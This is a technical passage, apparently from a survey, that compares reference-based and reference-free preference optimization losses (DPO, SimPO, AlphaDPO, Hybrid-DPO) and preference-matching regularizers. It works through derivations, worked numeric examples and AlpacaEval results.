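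Such a policy is far from uniform. With $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$, it makes a 200-token winner $e^{100}$ times as probable as a 200-token loser. It also encodes the preference labels in the training data, since it is defined only by ranking every recorded pair correctly. Nobody has such a model, and the definition doesn't determine the probabilities of any other responses. Restating the margin in terms of a reference policy doesn't explain why the margin should be constant.

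An experiment led Zhao and colleagues to this interpretation. Adding a margin to ordinary DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct lowered the average of four win rates by 0.74 points, and adding one to length-normalized DPO lowered it by 0.51. Meng and colleagues also found no benefit. With a margin, DPO's win rate went from 15.1% to 15.2% on Mistral-Base and from 26.8% to 23.0% on Mistral-Instruct. If a margin helps only when the reference is missing, it plausibly serves part of the same function as the reference. Meng and colleagues explain the result similarly, saying that DPO already has a margin for each pair.

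Zhao and colleagues then mixed the two references by giving the starting model's offset a weight $\alpha$ and the constant margin a weight $1-\alpha$. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives SimPO, and $\alpha=1$ gives length-normalized DPO. An intermediate value raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate of length-normalized DPO from 44.3% to 47.5%. In their complete method, the gain depended on the judge. Removing the mixture lowered the win rate from 51.7% to 50.5% with GPT-4 as judge, but raised it from 63.9% to 64.6% with Llama-3-70B.

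Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, likewise describe $\gamma$ as a fixed substitute for the reference's adaptive margin. They logged the reference model's log-ratio between winners and losers while training a one-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO, and it stayed within a fairly narrow range. However, they plotted batch averages, which don't show how much it varies between individual pairs, and a constant can't capture that variation.

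A constant margin also changes what the loss fits when preferences are uncertain. Suppose $y_1$ beats $y_2$ with probability $p$, and let $d$ be the difference between their SimPO scores before subtracting the margin. The expected loss is

$$-p\log\sigma(d-\gamma)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-d-\gamma).$$

SimPO's margin is subtracted from the winner's score difference, whichever response wins, so it exaggerates any preference the annotators have. For $p=0.75$, a margin of $\gamma=1$ moves the minimum from $d=1.10$ to $d=1.78$, but at $p=0.5$ it has no effect on the minimum. A reference's offset applies to the same response under either label, so an offset of 1 moves the minimum by exactly 1 in the same direction at both values of $p$, as in the previous section's example with three wins out of four.

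Meng and colleagues introduce the margin by analogy with classifiers, where requiring a wider gap between two classes often improves generalization. They also connect it to Bradley–Terry models of sport with a home advantage. The home team is known before a match, but SimPO always gives the advantage to the losing response, which is known only after the comparison. If two responses have equal scores and $\gamma=1$, the formula gives each a probability of 0.269 of beating the other, leaving 0.462 unaccounted for. The Rao–Kupper model, an extension of Bradley–Terry for contests that can end in a draw, has the same win probability and assigns the rest to ties, which preference datasets for SimPO do not record.

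The classifier analogy fits the experiments better. As Meng and colleagues raised $\gamma$, the model ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose at first and then fell. The average log-likelihood of winning responses also fell. Çağatan and Akgün trained the Pythia model with SimPO at a learning rate that works for DPO, and it degenerated at every margin they tried, including zero, with worse results at larger margins. At a fifth of that learning rate, SimPO performed well.

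### An entropy objective for the average

Çağatan and Akgün derive the bare loss from the maximum-entropy objective, as Liu and colleagues did before them, and present the result as a theoretical foundation for SimPO. They acknowledge that the derivation does not cover length normalization or the margin, which they add afterward as "post-hoc empirical modifications".

For length normalization one can do better by changing the objective. Take a finite set of responses to one prompt and average the entropy term over tokens:

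$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\,\frac{\log\pi(y\mid x)}{|y|}\right].$$

Çağatan and Akgün use this normalized term as a reward in their online experiments, but they don't derive its optimum. The method is the one by which *Triple Preference Optimization* (2024) derives the ordinary maximum-entropy policy. One adds a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1, and sets the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y\mid x)$ to zero:

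$$r(x,y)-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\big(\log\pi(y\mid x)+1\big)-\lambda=0.$$

The objective is concave, so this condition gives the maximum. Solving for the reward and subtracting two responses removes $\lambda$, just as $\log Z$ canceled in DPO:

$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x)+\beta\left(\frac{1}{|y_w|}-\frac{1}{|y_l|}\right).$$

The first two terms on the right are SimPO's score difference. The last is a correction from the 1 in the derivative. For $\beta=2$, a winner of 200 tokens and a loser of 400, the correction is 0.005, which is negligible beside values of $\gamma$ between 0.3 and 1.6. It matters only for very short responses, such as a winner of 2 tokens and a loser of 4, where it is 0.5. Apart from this correction, fitting Bradley–Terry preferences under the length-normalized entropy objective gives SimPO with $\gamma=0$, so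 this derivation doesn't produce the margin either.

This derivation agrees with the table of references above. The length-normalized log-ratio to uniform next-token choice is $\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi(y\mid x)+\log V$, so penalizing its average rewards length-normalized entropy. With equal rewards and no length cap, the optimum chooses uniformly among the ordinary tokens at each step. It differs from uniform next-token choice only in that it stops less often, so its average length is about 87,000 tokens instead of 32,000.

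The policy that the objective implies is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\exp\left(\frac{|y|\,\big(r(x,y)-\lambda\big)}{\beta}-1\right).$$

In the ordinary maximum-entropy policy, two responses with the same reward have the same probability. Under the length-normalized objective, they have nearly the same average log-probability per token, so their total probabilities can differ greatly. Suppose a prompt has 100 acceptable responses of two tokens and 100 of four tokens, all with reward 0, and $\beta=1$. Ordinary entropy gives each response a probability of 0.005. The length-normalized objective gives each short response 0.0097 and each long one 0.00026, so the short responses together have 97% of the probability.

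For a given difference in reward, the policy also favors the better response more strongly when both responses are longer. Suppose $\beta=2$ and two responses of equal length have rewards that differ by 0.1. The better one is $e$ times as probable as the other if both have 20 tokens, and $e^{20}$ (about 485 million) times as probable if both have 400. A response of length $|y|$ effectively has its own temperature, $\beta/|y|$, so the regularization almost vanishes for long responses even though $\beta$ is numerically much larger than in DPO.

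An annotator's reward differences thus set the ratio between two responses' total probabilities in the bare loss, but the gap between their average token log-probabilities in SimPO without a margin. In SimPO, a response's total log-probability is this average multiplied by its length. Two models, one trained with each loss, can fit the same preferences perfectly and still sample very different responses.

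### AlphaDPO's adjustable reference

Wu and colleagues themselves write that SimPO's assumption of a uniform reference lacks a solid theoretical foundation. They also object that one margin for all pairs ignores how strong each preference is. Their method, AlphaDPO, replaces the reference with

$$\hat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\propto U(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

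AlphaDPO replaces SimPO's margin $\gamma$ with $\gamma+\alpha M^*$. Here $M$ is DPO's implicit reward difference between winner and loser, and $M^*$ is $M$ minus its mean, divided by its standard deviation. In one Llama setting, $\gamma$ was 0.4 and $\alpha$ was 0.2, so the target was 0.4 for a pair with an average $M$ and 0.6 for a pair one standard deviation above the average. AlphaDPO therefore requires a wider gap on pairs where the policy has already moved further from the starting model in the right direction. Computing $M$ requires the starting model's log-likelihoods, so AlphaDPO, unlike SimPO, is not reference-free.

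With $\alpha=0$ the loss is SimPO. Setting $\alpha=1$ does not give DPO, although Wu and colleagues say it does. Before normalization and with $\gamma=0$, the policy's log-ratio cancels, leaving $\beta\log(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x))$. This matters little in practice, since they searched only values of $\alpha$ up to 0.2.

AlphaDPO had the highest length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 in all four settings tested. The two Llama rows use the same starting model but different reward models for labelling.

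| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | AlphaDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 40.2 | 43.8 | 46.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, stronger labels | 51.9 | 55.6 | 58.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 20.3 | 30.2 | 32.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 70.4 | 72.4 | 73.4 |

The constant part of the margin still mattered. Setting $\gamma=0$ lowered the win rate from 58.7% to 51.2% on Llama with stronger labels, but only from 32.3% to 31.9% on Mistral. Because the reference contains the policy being trained, Wu and colleagues treat it as a constant when they compute gradients. When they did not, the Llama model's win rate fell to 2.7%.

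On Llama with stronger labels, multiplying the reference $U$ by $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\alpha}$ and dividing it by $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\alpha}$ each gave 56.3%, slightly better than SimPO's 55.6%. Both changes helped even though they shift every pair's margin in opposite directions. On Mistral, multiplying by $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\alpha}$ gave 28.6%, below SimPO. Gains of this size are weak evidence that any of these distributions is the right reference.

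## Pairs that the starting model ranks the wrong way

Removing the reference makes the most difference on pairs where the starting model gives the loser the higher likelihood. Suppose the winner starts at −100 nats and the loser at −80, and $\beta=0.1$. DPO measures progress relative to this 20-nat gap, so its scaled margin starts at 0, while the margin in the bare reference-free loss starts at $0.1 \times (-20) = -2$, a deficit that training has to make up.

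### The gradient weight of one pair

The policy's log-ratio is $m=\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)$, and the reference's is $m_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Both losses have the form $-\log\sigma(z)$, with $z=\beta(m-m_{\mathrm{ref}})$ in DPO and $z=\beta m$ in the bare loss. In both, the weight from the gradient formula of Rafailov and colleagues is $\sigma(-z)$. Here $\beta=0.1$ and $m_{\mathrm{ref}}=-20$, so the weight is $\sigma(-0.1(m+20))$ in DPO and $\sigma(-0.1\,m)$ in the bare loss.

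| Policy's log-ratio $m$ | DPO weight | Bare-loss weight | DPO loss | Bare loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 (start) | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.693 | 2.127 |
| −10 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.313 | 1.313 |
| 0 (tie) | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.127 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.049 | 0.313 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.018 | 0.127 |

The bare loss gives the same weights as DPO, but at log-probability margins 20 nats higher. When the two responses are equally likely, DPO's weight has already fallen to 0.12, while the bare loss's weight is still about four times as large.

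The opposite happens if the starting model favors the winner by 20 nats. DPO again starts at 0.50, but the bare loss starts at 0.12. Compared with DPO, the bare loss therefore gives more weight to pairs that the starting model ranks the wrong way and less to pairs it ranks correctly.

### The implicit reward before training

DPO's implicit reward starts at zero for every response. The reference-free reward starts at $\beta$ times the starting model's log-likelihood, so it is −10 for the winner and −8 for the loser. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that the winner is preferred therefore starts at 50% with DPO and 12% with the reference-free loss.

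Training with the bare loss begins with all responses ranked by their probability under the starting model, so short and conventional responses rank high and long or unusual ones rank low. The preference data can correct this ranking for the responses that annotators compared and, through generalization, for similar ones. For other responses, a high score after training may still mean only that the text is common. SimPO starts with a ranking by average log-probability per token, which removes much of the effect of length but still favors common wording.

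### Likelihood as a quality score before DPO

Training likelihood to measure quality predates DPO. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *BRIO*, had BART, a summarization model, write several summaries of each news article, then picked the best and worst by word overlap with a human summary. BART gave the better one the higher probability only 54.80% of the time. Training the model to rank summaries by length-normalized log-probability raised this to 79.63%, but a model trained on the ranking loss alone could no longer generate summaries, so they added the usual supervised loss. Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, ranked responses by total log-likelihood and kept the model near its starting point with either a supervised term or a KL penalty. They noted that models tend to give long sentences too little probability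 and repetitive text too much. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, extended this method to human preferences, and *RRHF* (2023) ranked responses by average log-probability. These methods kept any link to the starting model separate from the score, whereas DPO made the reference part of the score.

### How often DPO corrects the order

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi et al., 2024) measures the ranking accuracy of preference-trained models, which is the share of pairs for which $\pi(y_w\mid x)\ge\pi(y_l\mid x)$. Reward accuracy for DPO is instead the share of pairs for which the winner has the higher log-ratio to the reference. In the example pair, DPO's reward order is correct once $m$ rises above −20, but the likelihood order is wrong until $m$ reaches 0.

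Most of the preference-tuned models tested had ranking accuracies below 60% on common preference datasets. These were the results on the AlpacaFarm validation set:

| Model | By total log-likelihood | By average log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 54% |
| Tülu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 53% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 54% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 53% |

Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue preferences and tracked how the model ranked 1,000 of the training pairs. When validation loss was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the starting model ranked wrongly. The loss fell mainly because the margin grew on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

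They explain this with a simple theorem. If the reference favors the loser by $c$ nats, the policy ranks the pair correctly exactly when the pair's DPO loss is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. For $c=20$ and $\beta=0.1$, this threshold is 0.127, the DPO loss at the tie in the table above. The threshold falls to 0.0067 for $c=50$ and to 0.000045 for $c=100$. A model can therefore reach a low average loss while leaving many pairs in the wrong order. The pairs that were hardest to correct also tended to have much longer responses.

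Meng and colleagues found a similar disagreement on UltraFeedback after training with DPO. Average log-probability gave the wrong order for almost half of the training pairs that DPO's reward ordered correctly. SimPO removes this disagreement by construction, which they consider an advantage.

But the order of two particular responses has little direct effect on what users see. A response with a log-likelihood of −80 nats would appear about twice in $10^{35}$ samples, so users won't see either response in the example pair word for word. Correcting the order matters only if it also makes other good responses more likely.

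Chen and colleagues tested the link between ranking accuracy and win rate, using GPT-4 to judge generated responses. During DPO training, both rose at first. Once the model's weights had moved far from their starting values, ranking accuracy continued to rise while the win rate fell. They also multiplied the reference's log-ratio in the loss by factors from 0 to 2, where 0 gives the reference-free loss and 1 gives DPO. The two measures moved together more closely at larger factors. Chen and colleagues suspect that pushing the margin too far damages the writing ability acquired in pretraining, and they don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of model quality.

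### When the optimum keeps the wrong order

The shrinking weight explains why DPO corrects the order slowly. In some cases, though, even perfect optimization would leave the loser ahead. If a share $p$ of annotators prefers $y_w$, the optimum that Chen and colleagues derive for DPO and RLHF is, in logarithms,

$$m^*=m_{\mathrm{ref}}+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For $p=0.75$ and $\beta=0.1$, the second term is 11 nats, so DPO's optimum moves the example pair only from −20 to −9. The less popular response is still about 8,000 times as probable as the preferred one. For this pair, the optimum ranks the preferred response higher only if more than 88% of annotators choose it. With a uniform reference, $m_{\mathrm{ref}}=0$, so the optimum always ranks the majority's choice higher.

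Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, build a theorem on this observation. They identify an implicit assumption in DPO: the RLHF-optimal policy must give the human-preferred response a higher probability than the other one. With $\Delta r$ as the difference in true reward, this requires

$$m_{\mathrm{ref}}>-\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

for every pair in the data. They claim that DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives if and only if this condition holds.

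The "only if" part of the theorem doesn't follow. The proof starts at the RLHF optimum for a pair that violates the condition, raises the winner's probability slightly, and shows that the DPO loss falls. But the calculation includes only comparisons that the winner won. On such data, raising the winner's probability lowers the loss whether or not the condition holds, so the same step would also contradict the "if" part.

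If both outcomes occur at the rates that the Bradley–Terry model predicts, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum whether or not the condition holds. For the example pair with $p=0.75$, the expected DPO loss is 0.562 at the RLHF optimum, $m=-9$, and 0.627 at the tie. Minimizing the DPO loss therefore doesn't move the policy away from the RLHF optimum, even though this pair fails the condition. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the algebra behind DPO holds regardless of which response the optimal policy favors. Their condition determines only whether the shared optimum agrees with the annotators' majority. Datasets that record only one outcome per pair raise a separate problem, which affects pairs whether or not they meet the condition. A later section covers that problem.

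Yang and colleagues also found that the condition failed on 45.5% of pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with $\beta=0.1$. The reference's log-ratios had a standard deviation of 46.69 nats, while $\Delta r/\beta$ averaged only 0.20. That average implies a mean reward difference of 0.02. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the typical winner would then win only 50.5% of comparisons, so the scores are probably on a smaller scale than Bradley–Terry rewards. If every pair had a reward difference of 2 and the log-ratios were roughly normally distributed, the condition would fail on about 30% of pairs. That share is still large, but it depends heavily on how the rewards are scaled.

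To enforce the majority's order, they propose Constrained Preference Optimization, a different method from the CPO of Xu and colleagues. It adds $\kappa\,\mathbb{E}[m]$ to the RLHF objective, which rewards the policy for favoring the recorded winners. The resulting loss is DPO with an extra margin for each pair,

$$\kappa\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}+\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

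With their value of $\kappa=0.25$, this margin would be about $7\times10^{42}$ for the example pair, and the gradient weight would stay at 1 throughout training. The experiments presumably used probabilities on another scale, such as averages per token.

In the main comparison, Yang and colleagues' method had a length-controlled win rate of 26.6% on AlpacaEval 2, against 25.9% for SimPO and 25.1% for DPO. They also weakened the starting model by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then trained it on the remaining pairs. With a newer judge model, DPO scored 15.5% to 17.2% in this test, and their method scored 24.3% to 27.6%. DPO did much worse from these weakened models, but the test did not include a reference-free loss.

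### Why a low likelihood may not be a mistake

So far, "the wrong way" has meant only that the starting model gives the losing response a higher likelihood than the winning one. The argument for keeping a reference is that this difference in likelihood often has nothing to do with quality.

Length alone can produce the 20-nat gap. If the winner has 20 more tokens than the loser and each extra token lowers its log-likelihood by about one nat, the starting model has made no error that training needs to fix. Chen and colleagues point out that winners are usually longer, which lowers their total log-likelihoods. This fits the accuracies of 40% to 42% in their table, which rise to 53% or 54% after length normalization. As the comparison with SimPO showed, subtracting the reference's log-likelihood removes much of this effect.

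Word frequency has a similar effect, and dividing by length doesn't remove it. Suppose two answers are identical except that one says "heart attack" and the other says "myocardial infarction", and the starting model gives the first a log-probability 5 nats higher. Annotators consider them equally good, so they choose each half the time. DPO's optimum keeps the 5-nat difference because the two rewards are equal. The bare loss reaches its optimum only when the two answers are equally probable, so it would train the model to use the technical term as often as the everyday one.

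A score based on likelihood alone can also favor a fluent answer over a correct one. A smoothly written answer with the wrong date may be far more probable under the starting model than an awkward answer with the right date. The bare loss would then start with the smooth answer scored higher, while DPO would start with both at zero because it scores only changes from the starting model.

The reference subtracts the starting model's whole preference, including any part that comes from a factual error or a bad habit. A log-ratio of −20 can arise because the winner is longer, uses rarer words or contradicts a falsehood the model has learned. The cause doesn't affect how fast DPO's weight falls or how hard the bare loss pushes.

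### Hybrid-DPO

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise called Hybrid-DPO. The paper uses the term "premature satisfaction" for when DPO's gradient fades while the policy still prefers the losing response. In its example, $\beta=1$, the reference's log-ratio is −3 and the policy's is −1. The policy still ranks the pair wrongly, but the gradient's weight has already fallen to 0.119.

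Choosing a better reference doesn't solve the problem. Even a Llama-3-8B model already trained with SimPO gave the loser the higher total log-likelihood on about 45% of UltraFeedback's training pairs. Hybrid-DPO instead replaces $m_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in the DPO loss with $\max(0,m_{\mathrm{ref}})$, so pairs where the reference favors the loser get the loss without a reference term, and the rest get the ordinary DPO loss. For a 20-nat gap, the starting weight is 0.88 when the reference favors the loser and 0.50 when it favors the winner.

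This rule doesn't correspond to any fixed reference distribution, because the offset depends on which response won. The identity

$$\max(0,m_{\mathrm{ref}})=\tfrac12 m_{\mathrm{ref}}+\tfrac12|m_{\mathrm{ref}}|$$

shows what the rule does instead. The first term is DPO's offset at half strength, and the second is a target margin that grows with the strength of the reference's preference, whichever response it favors. The table shows the effect on the optimum for the example pair if annotators disagree. Positive numbers mean that $y_w$ is ahead.

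| Share preferring $y_w$ | DPO | Hybrid-DPO | Bare loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −20 nats | −10 nats | 0 nats |
| 75% | −9.0 nats | 7.8 nats | 11.0 nats |
| 95% | 9.4 nats | 29.0 nats | 29.4 nats |

Hybrid-DPO keeps half of the starting model's preference when annotators are evenly split. When they largely agree, its optimum is close to that of the bare loss.

Yuan and colleagues compared the clipping rule (Hybrid-DPO) with DPO, starting from the same fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model and using identical training settings. Hybrid-DPO gave the winner a higher likelihood than the loser in 60.4% of evaluation pairs, compared with 55.9% for DPO. Its responses also won 55.9% of direct comparisons with DPO's. In their main experiments, they added a constant margin of 10 nats and used a model trained with SimPO as the reference. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were as follows:

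| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | Hybrid-DPO with both additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Base | 22.6 | 27.3 | 32.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 35.1 | 38.4 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 24.3 | 30.7 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 40.9 | 46.0 | 49.5 |

The clipping rule accounts for only about half of the gain over ordinary DPO on the two Llama models. Removing both additions lowered the full method's average score by 4.2 points, while ordinary DPO scored 8.9 points below the full method. The comparison with SimPO is uneven because the full method uses a reference model that had already been trained with SimPO.

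Yang and colleagues tested clipping without the additions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured a length-controlled win rate of 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for Constrained Preference Optimization. They didn't include DPO, so the comparison doesn't show whether clipping improved on it.

Clipping relies on the label being right whenever the starting model disagrees with it. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this can amplify label noise. If an annotator picked the wrong response in the example pair, DPO would start with a weight of 0.50, which would fall as the policy moved toward the error, while Hybrid-DPO and the bare loss would both start at 0.88.

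## Preference matching: when a uniform reference is the right target

A reference policy passes the starting model's tendencies on to the trained model, including those that conflict with what people prefer. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The right choice depends on whether customers' preferences split 90% to 10% or 20% to 80%, so a model advising the chain should reflect the actual split.

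To make a model reproduce the proportions of human preference, the right regularizer is entropy, which is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference and $\beta=1$. This is the strongest argument for a uniform reference because it derives the uniform distribution from a goal instead of assuming it.

A policy is preference matching, in their terms, if

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{r(x,y')}}.$$

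The right-hand side is the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model from two options to many. It gives the probability that a person would pick $y$ from all possible responses. If 70% of people prefer one response to another, a matching policy makes the first 7/3 times as probable as the second.

### Deriving the regularizer

Without a regularizer, a policy that maximizes reward always gives the most popular response, even if only 51% of people prefer it. Xiao and colleagues therefore add an unknown function $R$ of the response's probability to the reward. For one prompt with $k$ responses, the problem is

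$$\max_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k}\;\sum_i\pi_i\big(r_i+R(\pi_i)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i\pi_i=1.$$

With a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint, the optimum satisfies $r_i+R(\pi_i)+\pi_iR'(\pi_i)+\lambda=0$. Matching requires $r_i=\log\pi_i+c$, where $c$ is the same for all responses. Substituting this gives

$$R(\pi)+\pi R'(\pi)=-\log\pi+c'.$$

Differentiating removes the constant $c'$ and leaves a differential equation:

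$$\pi R''(\pi)+2R'(\pi)+\frac1\pi=0.$$

The first two terms are the second derivative of $\pi R(\pi)$, so integrating twice gives every solution:

$$R(\pi)=-\log\pi+C_1+\frac{C_2}{\pi}.$$

Neither constant affects the optimum. The first adds $C_1$ to the objective for every policy, and the second adds $kC_2$, because $\pi_i\cdot C_2/\pi_i=C_2$ for each of the $k$ responses. That leaves only $-\log\pi$, whose expectation is the entropy.

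The proof of uniqueness needs at least three responses. With two, $R(\pi)=-\log\pi+\pi/2-\pi^2/3$ also works, because the extra terms average to 1/6 however the probability is split between the two responses. Language models always have more than two possible responses, so this exception doesn't matter in practice.

Xiao and colleagues then let $R$ differ between responses, which covers the KL penalty. The solution keeps the same form, and $C_1$ must still be constant across responses to a prompt. A KL penalty equals $-\beta\log\pi+\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so it meets this condition only if $\beta=1$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is uniform. Using another divergence from the starting model doesn't remove the problem.

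The result depends on the exponential in the Bradley–Terry model. Xiao and colleagues also state a version for models that replace $e^r$ with another increasing function $g(r)$, but their proof assumes that normalizing the strengths shifts all rewards by the same constant, which is true only for exponentials. If $g(r)=r$ and two responses have strengths 3 and 1, a matching policy would give the first a probability of 0.75, but their regularizer gives it 1.

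### Apples, oranges and $\beta$

In another of their examples, people prefer apples to oranges by 70% to 30%, but a language model outputs apples 90% of the time and oranges 10%. Suppose training starts from this model and the reward captures human preferences perfectly. With $\beta=1$, the KL-regularized optimum multiplies the model's odds by the human odds, $9\times7/3=21$, so the trained model outputs apples 95.5% of the time. Training has moved the model further from the human 70%, even though the reward contains no error.

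| $\beta$ | Apples, starting model as reference | Apples, uniform reference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.7% | 52.1% |
| 1 | 95.5% | 70.0% |
| 0.1 | 99.998% | 99.98% |

With the starting model as reference, no positive $\beta$ gives 70%, because the model already favors apples too much and the reward pushes it further. If it had started at 60%, $\beta=1.9$ would give 70%, but the required $\beta$ would vary by question.

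A uniform reference preserves the proportions only at $\beta=1$. In general, it raises the human odds to the power $1/\beta$, so at $\beta=0.1$ the odds of 7 to 3 become about 4,800 to 1. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) makes the same point about RLHF and DPO, where the usual values of $\beta$ raise a population's preferences to the 10th or 100th power.

Xiao and colleagues leave a DPO counterpart of their method to future work, but the bare reference-free loss with $\beta=1$ is already one. At its minimum, the policy's odds between two compared responses equal the annotators' odds. Neither CPO nor SimPO has this property. CPO uses $\beta=0.1$ and adds a supervised term. SimPO divides by length, which for two 200-token responses and $\beta=2$ raises the annotators' odds to the 100th power, and its target margin exaggerates them further.

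### Which proportions a matching policy preserves

Matching is a sensible goal only for some prompts, and Xiao and colleagues restrict it to those with no single correct answer. The Bradley–Terry model does not distinguish mistakes from differences in taste. If 90% of annotators choose the right answer to a sum and 10% choose a wrong one, a matching policy that chooses between those two answers is therefore wrong 10% of the time.

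A matching policy also preserves proportions between strings, but not between the opinions they express. Suppose a model can recommend apples in 10 equally good ways and oranges in 100, and 70% of people prefer any apple answer to any orange answer. Matching makes each apple answer 7/3 times as probable as each orange answer. But the orange answers together have 81% of the probability, because there are ten times as many of them.

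### Preference collapse

If the starting model gives one of two responses nearly all the probability, the KL-regularized optimum does too. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme form of the reference's influence "preference collapse". In the previous section's example, the starting model favored one response by 20 nats, or odds of 485 million to 1. If 70% of people prefer the other response, the optimum at $\beta=1$ still favors the less popular one by 208 million to 1. With a uniform reference, it favors the more popular one by 7 to 3.

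To see how common such extreme odds are, they generated two random responses to each prompt with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The share of probability that the starting models gave the first response was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward models' preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect that differences in response length explain this.

Lopsided odds caused by length don't necessarily mean that an opinion has disappeared. Suppose a model recommends coffee and tea equally often, but its tea answers are 20 tokens longer. Each tea answer is then far less probable than each coffee answer, because the same total probability is spread over many more possible answers. Counting how often sampled answers recommend tea would be a better test for collapse.

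In an appendix, Xiao and colleagues also use the term for the effect of a small $\beta$, which can turn a 70% preference into more than 99% without any influence from the reference. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) uses it for reward maximization without a KL penalty. A uniform reference removes the collapse caused by the starting model, but not the collapse caused by a small $\beta$.

### Why exact matching produces nonsense

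The model in these experiments, Llama-2, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about $e^{1037}$ strings of 100 tokens. Suppose that ten tokens would make sense at each position. That gives $10^{100}$, or about $e^{230}$, sensible strings, and all the others are nonsense. If sensible strings have a reward of $a$ and nonsense has a reward of 0, the sensible strings' share of the probability under a uniform reference is

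$$\frac{e^{230+a/\beta}}{e^{230+a/\beta}+e^{1037}}.$$

At $\beta=1$, sensible text gets half the probability if $a=807$ and 99% if $a=812$.

Human judgements can't plausibly produce such a large gap. If annotators chose sensible text over nonsense in all but one of a million comparisons, the Bradley–Terry reward difference would be 13.8. The matching policy would then produce sensible text about once in $10^{344}$ samples. Each nonsense string would be a million times less probable than a sensible one, but there are so many nonsense strings that almost every response would be one of them.

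A smaller $\beta$ would help, since the reward difference needed is proportional to $\beta$. With a reward difference of 13.8, sensible text gets half the total probability at $\beta=0.017$. But at that value, the 70% preference for apples becomes odds of more than $10^{21}$ to 1. So a $\beta$ small enough to produce sensible text does not preserve the preference proportions, which were the reason for using a uniform reference.

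Xiao and colleagues recognize the difficulty and consider the uniform penalty practical only when there are few possible responses. When they tried direct preference matching anyway, OPT-1.3B had a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step. Llama-2-7B stayed much closer to normal text, with a perplexity of 7.15 against 5.48, although one sample consisted mostly of the word "thank" repeated. A high-entropy optimum would not produce such repetition, so it may come from a reward model that scores strange text unreliably.

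### The conditional variant and the return of the reference

To keep the model fluent, Xiao and colleagues apply the entropy regularizer only to natural-sounding responses, which they define as those to which the starting model gives a probability of at least $\alpha$. Other responses get the usual KL penalty with the starting model as reference. The objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}\right],\qquad \rho(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\ge\alpha,\\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

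They prove that the optimum preserves human proportions among the responses above the threshold.

Written this way, the variant is the KL-regularized objective with $\beta=1$ and a reference proportional to $\rho$, so it does reintroduce a reference. The starting model determines which responses count as natural text, but it no longer ranks those responses. This keeps the knowledge of language that a uniform reference lacks while removing the starting model's preference between apples and oranges.

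The choice of $\alpha$ matters for minority views. In the fruit example, both answers pass at $\alpha=0.05$, and the optimum is 70% apples. At $\alpha=0.3$, only apples pass, and their share rises to 95.9%, slightly further from 70% than the 95.5% under ordinary RLHF. A response that the starting model rarely gives can therefore lose more probability under this variant than under ordinary RLHF.

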